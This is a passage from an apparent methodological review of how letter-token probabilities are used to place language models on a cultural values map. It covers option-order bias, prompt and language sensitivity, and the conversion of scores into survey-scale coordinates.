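Interfaces that provide token probabilities usually limit them to the most likely candidates. The documentation of LangChain, a library for building software on language models, gives a range of 1 to 20 tokens per step for Gemini. This is enough when the model is about to answer with a letter, but otherwise one or both letters may be missing from the list. A missing letter can't be more probable than the last token listed, which sometimes gives a useful limit. For example, if A has 2% and the last token has 0.1%, then A's share of the two letters is at least 0.95. If both letters are missing, there is no score.

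Access has also become less reliable. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to request these probabilities. However, a user of the company's developer forum reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the feature works for Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for the two later models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another user says requests that had worked for the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro suddenly returned an error.

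Users report that access to token probabilities also varies among OpenAI's models. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user could get them from those two models with reasoning switched off, but received an empty list after asking for the answer in a fixed data format. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user got the top 20 tokens from GPT-5.4 but not from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. These are individual reports about models that now have successors, so they don't establish what the newest models return. They do suggest that researchers should test access for each model before planning a study, and save the raw probabilities in case the feature disappears.

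### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The first token after the prompt then begins the reasoning, so the logits of A and B at that point indicate very little about the eventual choice. Molfese and colleagues note that the letter method cannot handle such replies. Dang and Masud avoided the problem by testing models that answer directly, including a version of Qwen3 without a reasoning mode.

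One solution is to switch the reasoning off. This restores the first-token readout, but the score then applies to a mode that many users never see, and the model might choose differently after thinking about the dilemma. Another is to let the model reason and then read the logits at the place where the final letter appears. By then the reasoning has usually settled the matter, so P is close to 0 or 1, and a second run may settle it the other way. The score that corresponds to P is an average over possible chains of reasoning, which a researcher can estimate from $K$ runs:

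$$P \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_k.$$

Suppose seven of ten runs end with a P of 0.99 and three with a P of 0.01. The average is about 0.70, but any single run would make the model look almost certain. Averaging removes the letter method's main advantages, because the average contains sampling noise and each run takes as much computation as a written reply. Averaging may also be impossible with closed models. According to a forum post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has not provided token probabilities for any of its reasoning models, beginning with o1-preview.

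### Whether 0.82 is a degree of belief

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues against the kind of interpretation that would treat a P of 0.82 as the model being 82% in favour of the positive pole. The paper is about the probability of events in the world, and its main example is a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands on heads 60% of the time. A model trained only to continue text will give "heads" a probability that reflects how often people write the word, which depends on their writing habits as well as on how coins land. A model that has to predict the next toss should always answer "heads", because that is most likely to be right, so its probability for "heads" should be close to 100%. The figure of 60% appears only if someone asks for the chance of heads and the model states it in its answer.

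A model can produce all three results even if it represents the coin's behavior exactly. Researchers often find that instruction-tuned models' token probabilities exceed their accuracy, and they usually call this overconfidence. Wagner and Abend consider that label a category error, because training a model to give the best response doesn't require it to spread its probability in proportion to its uncertainty.

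A value dilemma has no true frequency to get wrong, so the argument doesn't carry over completely. But "What will you do (A/B)?" does ask for a response, and training for good responses can inflate a slight preference. Developers commonly train a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. For the usual form of this penalty, and a reply that consists of one letter, the ideal result of the training is

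$$z_{pos} - z_{neg} = \log\frac{p_0(pos)}{p_0(neg)} + \frac{r_{pos} - r_{neg}}{\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability before this training, $r$ is the reward for each answer and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier model was indifferent and the positive-pole answer earns 0.15 more reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the logit difference is 1.5 and P is 0.82. With $\beta = 0.05$, the difference is 3 and P is 0.95. The preference in the reward is identical, but the second model looks considerably more secular or self-expressive. Real training doesn't reach this ideal exactly, but the example shows why a higher P in Gemma than in Llama need not mean that Gemma has the stronger preference.

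Comparisons within one model are safer, since a country prompt doesn't change its training. Whether a score is above or below 0.5 is also easier to interpret than its distance from 0.5, but the cultural map uses the distance.

P also isn't the share of a population that would choose an option. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a model that says the Earth is round in 80% of its replies, says it is flat in 10% and is unsure in the rest, roughly matching American adults' answers in a 2022 survey. Each user gets only one of these answers, and some are confidently told that the Earth is flat. Similarly, a P of 0.7 on the holiday dilemma doesn't mean that the model predicts 70% of people would support the plan.

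Wagner and Abend recommend having the model state probabilities in its answer instead. The conference abstract, *Position*, calls this the only theoretically sound method. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated too, but cite evidence that these are better calibrated than token probabilities and argue that further training can improve them. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used this approach with 144 questions from the World Values Survey. After seeing five examples of the format, their models wrote a percentage for each answer option. Because this method needs only the model's text output, they could include GPT-5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

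Stated percentages are suitable for comparison with the spread of answers in a country, but less suitable as a replacement for P in a dilemma. A model asked how likely it is to support elective holidays has to describe itself, as it would in a survey, and may give the same cautious, middling answers that Dang and Masud designed the dilemmas to avoid.

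## How much the score changes with option order, wording and language

The letter method gives the same score every time a researcher runs the same prompt, but it can give a very different score after a change unrelated to values, such as swapping the letters of the two options. A reader can conclude less from a score that varies more under such changes.

### Value preference and letter preference

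Option-order bias is easiest to analyse by splitting the logit difference into two parts. Let $v$ be the model's preference for the positive-pole option and $b$ its preference for the letter A, both measured in logits. Let $d_A$ be the difference $z_{pos} - z_{neg}$ when the positive-pole option has the letter A, and $d_B$ the same difference when that option has the letter B. Then

$$d_A = v + b, \qquad d_B = v - b.$$

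Suppose the model slightly favours elective holidays, with $v = 0.5$, and has a bias of $b = 2$ towards A. If support for the policy is option A, the logit difference is 2.5 and P is 0.92. If support is option B, the difference is −1.5 and P is 0.18. A researcher who used only one order would conclude that the model clearly supports the policy or clearly opposes it, depending on the order.

Running the dilemma in both orders separates the two preferences:

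$$v = \frac{d_A + d_B}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{d_A - d_B}{2}.$$

After scoring a dilemma in both option orders, the researcher can average either the two probabilities or the two logit differences. The mean of the probabilities is 0.55. The mean of the logit differences is 0.5, which converts to a P of 0.62, the score this model would have without any letter preference. The mean of the probabilities is lower because P flattens out near 0 and 1. A strong letter preference pushes one probability close to 1 and the other close to 0, so their mean is about 0.5 for almost any modest value preference $v$.

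| Letter preference $b$ (with $v$ = 0.5) | P, positive pole is A | P, positive pole is B | Mean of the two | Error from random assignment, 30 dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 | ±0.04 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.60 | ±0.08 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.55 | ±0.13 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.51 | ±0.17 |

Averaging logit differences assumes that the two preferences add together. This can't be tested with the two orders alone, because two unknowns can always be chosen to fit two measurements. The template also lists option A first, so $b$ combines a preference for the letter A with a preference for whichever option comes first. Separating these requires listing option B first in some prompts.

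Other researchers use this kind of average for longer lists of options. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that averages log-probabilities over every rotation of the list and divides out the model's general preference for each label. On two tasks with 20 options, the share of answers that flipped fell from 0.33 to between 0.14 and 0.18. With two options, averaging log-probabilities over the rotations is the same as averaging $d_A$ and $d_B$.

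### One order per dilemma, or both

Dang and colleagues pose each dilemma in one randomly chosen order. Over a very large set of dilemmas, a model's preference for one answer letter would favour both poles equally, but with about 30 dilemmas per survey question, it usually favours one pole over the other.

The last column of the table gives the 95% range for the error in the average score, assuming all 30 dilemmas have the same $v$ and $b$. With $b = 2$, each dilemma's score is 0.37 above or below the two-order mean, depending on the assigned order. Dividing 0.37 by the square root of 30 gives a standard error of 0.068, so the 95% range for the survey question is ±0.13, or about 1.2 points on a ten-point survey scale. For a whole axis of 150 dilemmas, the range narrows to ±0.06.

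When letters are assigned at random, one pole gets the letter A in at least 18 of the 30 dilemmas more than a third of the time. In the example, the average P is 0.63 if the positive pole gets A in exactly 18 dilemmas and 0.48 if the negative pole does. These averages are on opposite sides of the midpoint, even though the model's preferences are the same.

Giving each pole the letter A in exactly half the dilemmas would remove most of this error if the letter preference is similar across dilemmas. Running every dilemma in both orders removes the error for each dilemma and also measures $b$. This takes only one extra forward pass per dilemma, or 300 for the whole test set. Dang and colleagues don't report a check of this kind.

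Dang and colleagues' confidence intervals partly account for this problem. They come from resampling the 300 dilemmas 10,000 times, which treats the effect of the letters as part of the ordinary variation between dilemmas. The researchers also fixed the random seed, so the assignment of letters may have been the same in every condition. If it was, part of the error would cancel when they compared a model with and without a country prompt.

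Resampling cannot correct the pull towards 0.5, however, because the pull affects every resample alike. The pull matters most if the letter preference changes between conditions. Suppose a country prompt leaves $v$ at 0.5 but reduces $b$ from 2 to 0.5. The two-order mean of P rises from 0.55 to 0.62, so the model seems to have moved towards the positive pole although its preference between the options hasn't changed.

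### How strong the letter preference is in practice

Soon after researchers began giving surveys to language models, they found that the models favored certain answer letters. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found that models' answers became nearly evenly spread when the option order was randomized (recounted in Won, Jang and Kim, 2026, *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*). Position bias therefore accounted for much of the apparent difference in opinion between models.

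In the same year, Zheng and colleagues published *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. According to Didenko and colleagues, the paper showed that option labels influence the answers more than option positions do. Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction, which *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes. It reorders the options for a small number of questions, uses those to estimate the model's preference for each label, and removes that preference from the answers to all the other questions. This takes fewer runs than testing every question in every order, but it assumes that the preference is similar from question to question.

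The direction of the bias varies. Didenko and colleagues cite a preference for A across 43 models. Rupprecht and colleagues ran 334,800 simulated interviews with World Values Survey questions and found a preference for the last option in almost all of their 18 models. Researchers therefore have to measure the bias in the model they are testing rather than borrow a correction from another study. Didenko and colleagues add that neither telling the model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason first eliminates the bias.

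Averaging over both option orders can hide a model's bias toward one letter. Won and colleagues gave nine commercial models 18 dilemmas in Korean and collected 40 one-letter replies to each, 20 in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, so its average was 0.50, the same score an undecided model would get. Claude Fable 5 chose the same option 93% of the time, changing its letter when the options swapped places.

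In the first pattern, called a position lock, the more probable letter stays the same in both orders. In the notation above, this happens whenever $b$ is larger than $v$, ignoring signs. Opus was locked on 11 of the 18 dilemmas and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 18. A model that picked letters at random would give the same majority letter in both orders on about 34% of dilemmas, not counting ties. Claude Sonnet 5, locked on 9 of 18, was not clearly above that level.

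The locks made Opus look much less decisive than it was. Won and colleagues measured decisiveness as the average distance of the score from 0.5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Opus scored 0.34 overall, but 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where its choice of letter followed the content. A locked model would also sit close to the middle of both scales on a cultural map, and a reader could mistake it for a moderate one.

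How often a model locks also depends on how the researcher accesses it. When Won and colleagues switched from a subscription client to the developer interface, Opus's locked share fell from 61% to 39%, and turning on reasoning lowered it to 22%. For DeepSeek, a reasoning model that had too little room to reason in the first client, the share fell from 100% to 22%. The letter method requires an immediate answer, so it may test reasoning models under the condition where the letter most affects their answers.

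These results all come from written replies. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) studies the order of questions, using the same readout as Dang and colleagues on what appears to be the same Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. Despite such shifts, across 72 sets of human data, the probability that a respondent's two answers disagree is about the same in both question orders. Kang tested whether this also holds for the model's probabilities.

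In 13 of the test's 18 question pairs, the answers were labelled A and B, and Kang ran each of these pairs with both assignments of letters to answers. In 4 of the 13, the model matched the human pattern with one assignment but not the other. For a pair from 1997, the difference in disagreement probability between the two question orders was −0.56 with one assignment and 0.92 with the other, so the average of 0.18 is far from both.

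Dang and colleagues pose each dilemma in a separate prompt, so the order of questions shouldn't affect their scores. Kang's finding that the model was nearly certain in 17 of the 18 pairs is more relevant to them. In each of those pairs, one of the two answers had over 99% of the probability at more than half of the points where Kang took a reading. When asked to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the poll, the model was still nearly certain in 7 of 8 pairs.

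If the dilemmas produce the same near-certainty, most values of P are close to 0 or 1, and the average over 30 dilemmas is little more than a count of those in which the model chose the positive pole. The two-order mean for a single dilemma is then likely to be near 0, near 1, or, if the model picks the same letter in both orders, near 0.5. The method would lose much of the fine detail that is its main attraction. Dang and colleagues could settle whether this happens by publishing the distribution of P.

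Every prompt in Kang's study stated what each letter meant, and tokens other than the two answers never had more than about two ten-millionths of the probability. At least for this model, a clear format can bring the total probability of the valid answers, M, very close to 1.

### Comparing readouts and model sizes

Shen and colleagues tested whether another readout would avoid these problems. They used 206 questions from the World Values Survey and models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They varied the prompt style, reversed the letters of the options, and replaced the letters with other labels, such as the digits 0 to 3. To compare two versions, they recorded the mismatch rate and how far the whole distribution moved. The second measure is needed to detect shifts that leave the top answer unchanged, such as a drop in its probability from 90% to 60%.

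All three readouts (whole-answer likelihood, generated text and letter probabilities) changed considerably. When the options changed, whole-answer likelihood was the most stable, and generated text was more stable than letter probabilities for the Llama and Qwen families. When the prompt style changed, neither generated text nor letter probabilities was consistently more stable than the other.

Larger models were more stable with every readout. The 2026 dilemma results came from models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, which are at the small end of the range Shen and colleagues tested, so instability is a concern. Those results may also exaggerate how unstable the method would be with a leading model.

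Most models that were sensitive to prompt style were also sensitive to changes in the options. Across models, the correlation between the two mismatch rates was 0.90 for letter probabilities and 0.93 for generated text. Swapping the option letters can therefore be a quick way to check whether a model is likely to be sensitive to rewording too, but Shen and colleagues conclude that a study should vary both the options and the prompt style.

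### Changes in wording

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of how wording affects a model's position on the cultural map. Nguyen and Ahmad gave the map's ten survey questions to twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and the Arabic-oriented AceGPT-7B. They scored written answers to direct questions, not letter probabilities for dilemmas.

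Each survey question kept the same wording but came with 30 different introductions, made from ten descriptions of the respondent in three tones. The descriptions included "an average human being", "a typical person" and "a world citizen". The standard introductions said only that this person was responding to a survey question. The friendly ones included an invitation to share honest thoughts, and the combative ones included a demand for a direct and decisive answer.

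For every model $m$ and question $q$, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated three standard deviations. The first, $\sigma_{seed}$, measures how much the answers vary over ten runs of one prompt with different random seeds. Then $\sigma_{prompt}$ measures how much they vary over the 30 introductions, and $\sigma_{culture}$ how much the average answers of the twelve models differ from one another. They combined these into a noise-to-signal ratio:

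$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{seed}(m,q) + \sigma_{prompt}(m,q)}{\sigma_{culture}(q)}.$$

On the ten-point question about God, for example, Gemma2-2B's answers had a standard deviation of 1.62 across seeds and 1.52 across introductions, which add up to 3.14. The models' averages had a standard deviation of 1.90, so the ratio is 3.14/1.90, or 1.65. When the ratio is above 1, a single run of the question can't reliably distinguish the model from the average of the group.

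The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers (42%), and exceeded 2 for 14 of them. The median ratio was 0.87, and the highest was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B on abortion.

| Survey question | Median ratio | Share of models above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of children | 0.00 | 25% |
| Respect for authority | 0.42 | 33% |
| Homosexuality | 0.57 | 27% |
| Signing petitions | 0.81 | 50% |
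| Happiness | 0.87 | 33% |
| Importance of God | 0.95 | 42% |
| Trust | 0.96 | 42% |
| National pride | 1.05 | 64% |
| Post-materialism | 1.18 | 50% |
| Abortion | 1.38 | 55% |

The ratio varied even more between models than between questions. Qwen2.5-3B had no ratio above 1, while Yi-6B exceeded 1 on nine of the ten questions. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two, so the larger model was less stable in this case.

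A question can have a low median even when some models are unstable on it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B always gave homosexuality the highest rating, which kept the median low. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave one rating with the first standard introduction and a different one with 25 of the other 29.

Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, which is comparable to the distances between countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. On average, the friendly and combative tones both moved models towards Self-Expression and Secular-Rational values, and the combative tone raised the Secular-Rational coordinate by 0.51. Demanding a decisive answer can therefore move a model in the same direction as replacing direct questions with dilemmas did in Dang and colleagues' study.

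Small changes to the survey question also affect the results. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because one model had refused to answer the original wording. With this wording, the median ratio was 1.45 and the maximum was 7.31. When they went back to asking how important God is, the median fell to 0.95.

The ratio has some weaknesses as a test. Its denominator measures differences among twelve particular models, not among countries, so a group of very similar models would get high ratios even if each were fairly stable. Nguyen and Ahmad deliberately chose an upper bound for the noise by adding its two terms. The usual formula for independent sources gives a lower total and would reduce Gemma2-2B's ratio on God from 1.65 to about 1.17. The ratio also applies to a single run with a single introduction. Averaging over many introductions reduces the noise but can't remove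 a shift that most of them share.

A logit readout would set $\sigma_{seed}$ to zero but would not remove the sensitivity to wording. Based on the published standard deviations, about 15 of the 117 pairs would then remain above 1, down from 49. This estimate is rough, because $\sigma_{prompt}$ and $\sigma_{culture}$ would also change if recalculated from letter probabilities. No comparable figures exist for the dilemmas, since Dang and colleagues report results for only one template.

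### Reversed scales and a neutral option

The problem extends beyond small models and the cultural map. In an earlier study, *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell gave 180 opinion questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", or asked for the full text of the answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their human data.

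They also tested values indirectly by asking the models to judge job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences between the letters changed when the prompt asked for reasons before the rating, and for some values they changed when the model took the role of a career coach instead of a hiring manager. Presenting values in a concrete situation therefore isn't enough to make the measurement stable.

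Khan and colleagues also grouped countries by only one or two of six cultural dimensions, and the results matched the groups based on all six hardly better than chance. This was true of human data as well as model answers, so any cultural map with few dimensions may be misleading. In another experiment, they asked the models to answer as people from particular countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Optimising the prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94.

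Earlier research had found that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues reproduced unequal preferences with a four-point scale, which had no midpoint and so forced the model to favor one side. When they used a five-point scale with a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose that option in every comparison.

They interpret the unequal preferences as a product of the forced choice. But the two results are compatible if a model slightly favors one option over the other and strongly favors a neutral option over both. Suppose option A's logit is 0.3 above option B's, and a neutral option's logit is 5 above B's. The model would choose the neutral option about 98% of the time, yet the probing score for A against B would be 0.57. The score correctly gives the direction of the preference, but it doesn't show that the model would nearly always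 choose the neutral option if it were available. Adding a neutral option to a sample of the dilemmas would show how often this happens.

### Changes in language

Dang and colleagues' dilemmas are all in English, even when the target country is Vietnam, India or Mexico. Nguyen and Ahmad also used only English. Several other 2026 studies changed the language, with mixed results.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four large models agreed with statements from an online debating site, in English and Chinese. The researchers scored the written answers from −2 to 2 on six cultural dimensions. GPT-4.1's score for long-term orientation rose from 0.18 in English to 0.64 in Chinese, and DeepSeek-R1's scores also changed significantly on two dimensions. Most other comparisons showed no significant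 difference. Some dimensions had few statements (only 24 for long-term orientation), so the study could have missed moderate effects. The researchers used machine translation and had no Chinese speaker check it.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked models to predict how people in different societies would rate the appropriateness of a behaviour. Switching from English to the local language modestly improved the predictions for 16 societies, reducing the error by 0.02 to 0.11 scale points and raising the correlation between predicted and actual differences between societies by 0.04 to 0.12. Every model still predicted less variation between societies than the survey found. These figures may not apply to dilemmas, where the model makes a choice instead of predicting other people's answers.

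The closest parallel to the letter method is a study of JEV, a model that returns a probability for every answer option and never writes text. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) gave JEV a 24-question values survey in English and Arabic, with Saudi personas, American personas and no persona, using eight versions of the request. JEV's answers were almost perfectly repeatable, with a coefficient of 0.997 out of 1, but they still varied with language. The difference between Saudi and American personas had the same direction in all eight versions but was smaller in Arabic. Asseri and Asseri also combined personas in one language with questions in the other, and linked the smaller difference mainly to the language of the questions.

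Language can also change how often a model reasons before answering. When Won and colleagues repeated their 18 dilemmas in English with the same reasoning settings, Opus used its reasoning mode for 562 of 720 prompts, compared with 150 of 717 in Korean. The models kept the same order of decisiveness, but their individual scores shifted.

Translating the dilemmas can change the score for reasons other than language. A translation also changes the wording, so a difference between languages should count as an effect of language only if it is larger than the difference caused by rewording within one language. The letter preference may also differ between languages. A stronger letter preference pulls the average P towards 0.5, which alone could make a model look more moderate in Vietnamese than in English. The language of the prompt should also vary independently of any country it names. *When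 AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* varied the two separately where possible, but could not do so for countries such as Nigeria, where the study language was English anyway.

*Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) shows that multilingual dilemmas are feasible. Its researchers generated a set in Chinese with a DeepSeek model and translated it for tests in six languages. Starting from Chinese has the same drawback as starting from English, because the situations still come from a single language after translation.

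### Reporting a score

A sound report of a probing score covers both option orders of every dilemma. It gives both the two-order mean of P and the score based on the averaged logit differences, because a large gap between them means the model strongly prefers one letter. It also gives the share of dilemmas on which the model picks the same letter in both orders. Won and colleagues advise against interpreting a score near the middle until this share is low enough to rule out a lock on one letter.

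Researchers should choose several prompt templates before they see any results, and report the scores for each. Otherwise they could pick the template whose tone produces the score they expect. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the whole design in advance for the same reason.

Confidence intervals should reflect the choice of templates as well as the choice of dilemmas. Dang and colleagues resample only the dilemmas, so their intervals show how much a result might change with other dilemmas in the same template. Resampling both would give wider, more realistic intervals. With only three or four templates, though, those intervals would be rough, and it would be better to report the score for each template separately.

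Results for each survey question belong beside the map position, since two models can reach the same position with quite different answers. Nguyen and Ahmad would exclude questions with a noise-to-signal ratio above 1 from any cultural interpretation. In their data, this would remove a median of four of the ten questions per model. The excluded questions would differ between models, so the remaining scores would no longer measure the same thing. Keeping all ten questions and showing the uncertainty of each seems better.

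None of this is expensive with a logit readout. Running 300 dilemmas in both orders with ten templates takes 6,000 forward passes per condition.

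## From letter probabilities to a position on the cultural map

Dang and colleagues reduce the 300 probing scores, one for each test dilemma, to two coordinates on the cultural map. They convert each score into an answer on the original survey scale, average these answers for each of the ten survey questions, and combine the ten averages into the two coordinates.

### Stretching P to the survey scale

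The conversion is linear. If $x_{neg}$ is the survey code at the negative pole and $x_{pos}$ the code at the positive pole, the converted answer is

$$x = x_{neg} + P\,(x_{pos} - x_{neg}).$$

The question on whether homosexuality is justifiable runs from 1 (never) to 10 (always), so a P of 0.8 becomes 1 + 0.8 × 9, or 8.2. Averaging the scores before or after this step gives the same result.

Some scales are reversed, so a P of 0.8 becomes 2.8 on the question about God and 1.6 on the question about happiness. The last column of the table, taken from the University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data*, gives each question's correlation with its axis across 65 societies surveyed in the 1990s.

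| Question | Negative to positive pole | P = 0.5 | P = 0.8 | Correlation with axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional to Secular-Rational** | | | | |
| Importance of God | 10 to 1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 0.91 |
| Autonomy of children | −2 to 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.88 |
| Abortion | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 0.78 |
| National pride | 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.78 |
| Respect for authority | 1 to 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.72 |
| **Survival to Self-Expression** | | | | |
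| Post-materialism | 1 to 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.86 |
| Happiness | 4 to 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.81 |
| Homosexuality | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 0.78 |
| Signing petitions | 3 to 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.77 |
| Trust | 2 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.56 |

Reversed scales are easy to get wrong. Dang and colleagues wrote the country profiles for their prompts using the answer closest to each country's average. The profiles describe the typical Dane as "Not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "Not at all happy", although both countries report high happiness in surveys. Someone probably read the happiness scale backwards. The paper doesn't show whether the map calculation has the same problem.

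A P of 0.5 gives the midpoint of each scale, which is often far from the average country. On national pride, the midpoint lies between "quite proud" and "not very proud". According to the profiles, the average is closest to "very proud" in India, Mexico and Vietnam and to "quite proud" in Denmark. A model with no preference would therefore look less patriotic than any of these four countries.

### From ten answers to two coordinates

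The ten converted answers are on different scales, so the next step standardises them. If $m_i$ is the average of question $i$ across countries and $s_i$ is its standard deviation, then

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - m_i}{s_i}, \qquad F_k = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_{ik}\, z_i,$$

where $F_k$ is the score on axis $k$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of question $i$ on that axis. Dang and colleagues obtain the weights from a factor analysis of country averages, with varimax, the usual rotation for this map. They then apply these weights unchanged to the models.

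The weights aren't printed, but the Denver correlations allow a rough estimate. If each axis depended only on its own five questions, each weight would be the question's correlation divided by the sum of the five squared correlations. For the Self-Expression axis, this gives 0.30 for post-materialism, 0.28 for happiness, 0.27 for homosexuality, 0.26 for petitions and 0.19 for trust. With these weights, a model that leans the same way on every question lands further from the average than its individual answers suggest. For example, a model one standard deviation above the average country on all five questions scores 1.30, which exceeds 1 because few countries are equally high on all five.

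A question's influence also depends on how much countries differ on it. The next table shows the effect of raising P from 0.5 to 0.8 on one question. The standard deviations are assumed but realistic in size.

| Question | Change in converted answer | Assumed standard deviation across countries | Change in standard deviations | Change in axis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.35 | 0.36 |
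| Trust | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| Happiness | 0.9 | 0.25 | 3.6 | 1.00 |

Average happiness varies little between countries, so the same change in P moves the model almost three times as far on happiness as on homosexuality. This is unfortunate, because the homosexuality dilemmas had the best support in the survey of 65 Vietnamese respondents, while the happiness dilemmas had no detectable link with people's direct answers. Publishing the weights and standard deviations would let readers see which dilemmas determine a model's position.

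### Two principal-component maps

Tao and colleagues fitted their principal component analysis to individual responses and standardised the models' answers with the means and standard deviations of those responses. Nguyen and Ahmad fitted the analysis to 88 country means. Principal components summarise all the variation in the answers, whereas factor analysis in the strict sense uses only the variation that the questions share. The choice between these two methods probably matters less than the choice between fitting to individuals and fitting to countries.

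People within a country disagree, so individual answers vary more than country averages do. If the standard deviation of happiness is 0.75 among individuals, the 0.9-point change in the table is 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 3.6 among countries. A model's answer can therefore be within the usual range for individuals even when it would be very unusual as a country average.

Both studies then convert the component scores to map units with the same constants:

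$$x = 1.81\,PC_1 + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61\,PC_2 - 0.01.$$

Here $x$ is the Self-Expression coordinate and $y$ the Secular-Rational one. The shared constants don't guarantee that one unit represents the same difference in answers on both maps. GPT-4o has similar coordinates on both, (3.66, 0.18) in Nguyen and Ahmad's study and (3.35, 0.50) in the reference they take from Tao and colleagues. But agreement on one model doesn't establish that the scales match throughout, so comparing distances across papers is risky.

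### Distance to a country

The distance between a model $m$ and a country $c$ is the length of the straight line between them:

$$d = \sqrt{(x_m - x_c)^2 + (y_m - y_c)^2}.$$

Dang and colleagues report these distances for the three models without a country prompt:

| Model | Denmark | Vietnam | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.71 | 1.80 | 2.45 | 2.65 |
| Qwen | 2.08 | 2.97 | 3.59 | 3.81 |
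| Gemma | 2.14 | 3.05 | 3.66 | 3.90 |

Llama is the closest to all four countries, and Dang and Masud had already called it the most human-aligned of the three. But it may be closest because its letter probabilities are closer to 0.5, either because its training sharpened them less or because it has a strong letter preference. If so, all its converted answers move towards the middle of their scales, which could bring it closer to every country without making its values more like theirs.

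Straight-line distance also ignores which combinations of values are common. Rich countries tend to rank high on both axes, as Inglehart and Welzel (2005) noted in *Exploring the Unknown*, and Dang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.474 between the axes across countries. Suppose one model is one standard deviation higher than a country on both axes, and another is one standard deviation higher on one axis and one lower on the other. Both are 1.41 standard deviations away in a straight line. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation, is 1.16 for the first model and 1.95 for the second, because the second combination is much rarer among countries.

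The correlation is puzzling. Varimax keeps the axes at right angles, so principal components fitted to country averages would be uncorrelated across those countries. Estimated factor scores can be somewhat correlated, but 0.474 seems high. Dang and colleagues may have calculated it from different coordinates, and they should say which ones they used.

### Confidence and strength of attitude

Converting P to a survey scale assumes that confidence in a choice measures the strength of an attitude. A respondent who answers 8 out of 10 on homosexuality expresses fairly strong acceptance, but a P of 0.8 only means that the model gives one letter four times the probability of the other. Mild acceptance is enough to settle a choice, so someone whose attitude is a 6 might choose the more accepting option in every dilemma without hesitation, and the conversion would score them as a 10.

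Suppose each dilemma has a tipping point on the survey scale, and people choose the accepting option if their attitude is above it. Having lunch with a gay colleague might have a low tipping point, and hosting a same-sex wedding against one's parents' wishes a high one. The conversion would be accurate if the tipping points were spread evenly from 1 to 10. A person at 6 would then accept in five ninths of the dilemmas, giving an average P of about 0.56, which converts back to 6. But if all the tipping points were at 5.5, the same person would accept every time and score 10, while a person at 5 would never accept and would score 1.

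The raters' neutrality check excludes one-sided items, but it probably also concentrates the tipping points near the middle, where small differences in attitude have the largest effect on the score. Educational tests deal with this by mixing easy and hard questions. A set of dilemmas could similarly include a range of tipping points, estimated from human answers.

Qwen may hold some mild views with certainty. When Dang and Masud asked it the survey questions directly, 40% of its answers stayed at 5 or 6 out of 10 whichever country the prompt named. They regard these as safe, neutral answers that hide its preferences. That could be right, but a model that firmly held a mild view would also answer 6 every time. The same model could get a P close to 1 on a dilemma, because a dilemma has no moderate option.

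### Why a model can land beyond every country

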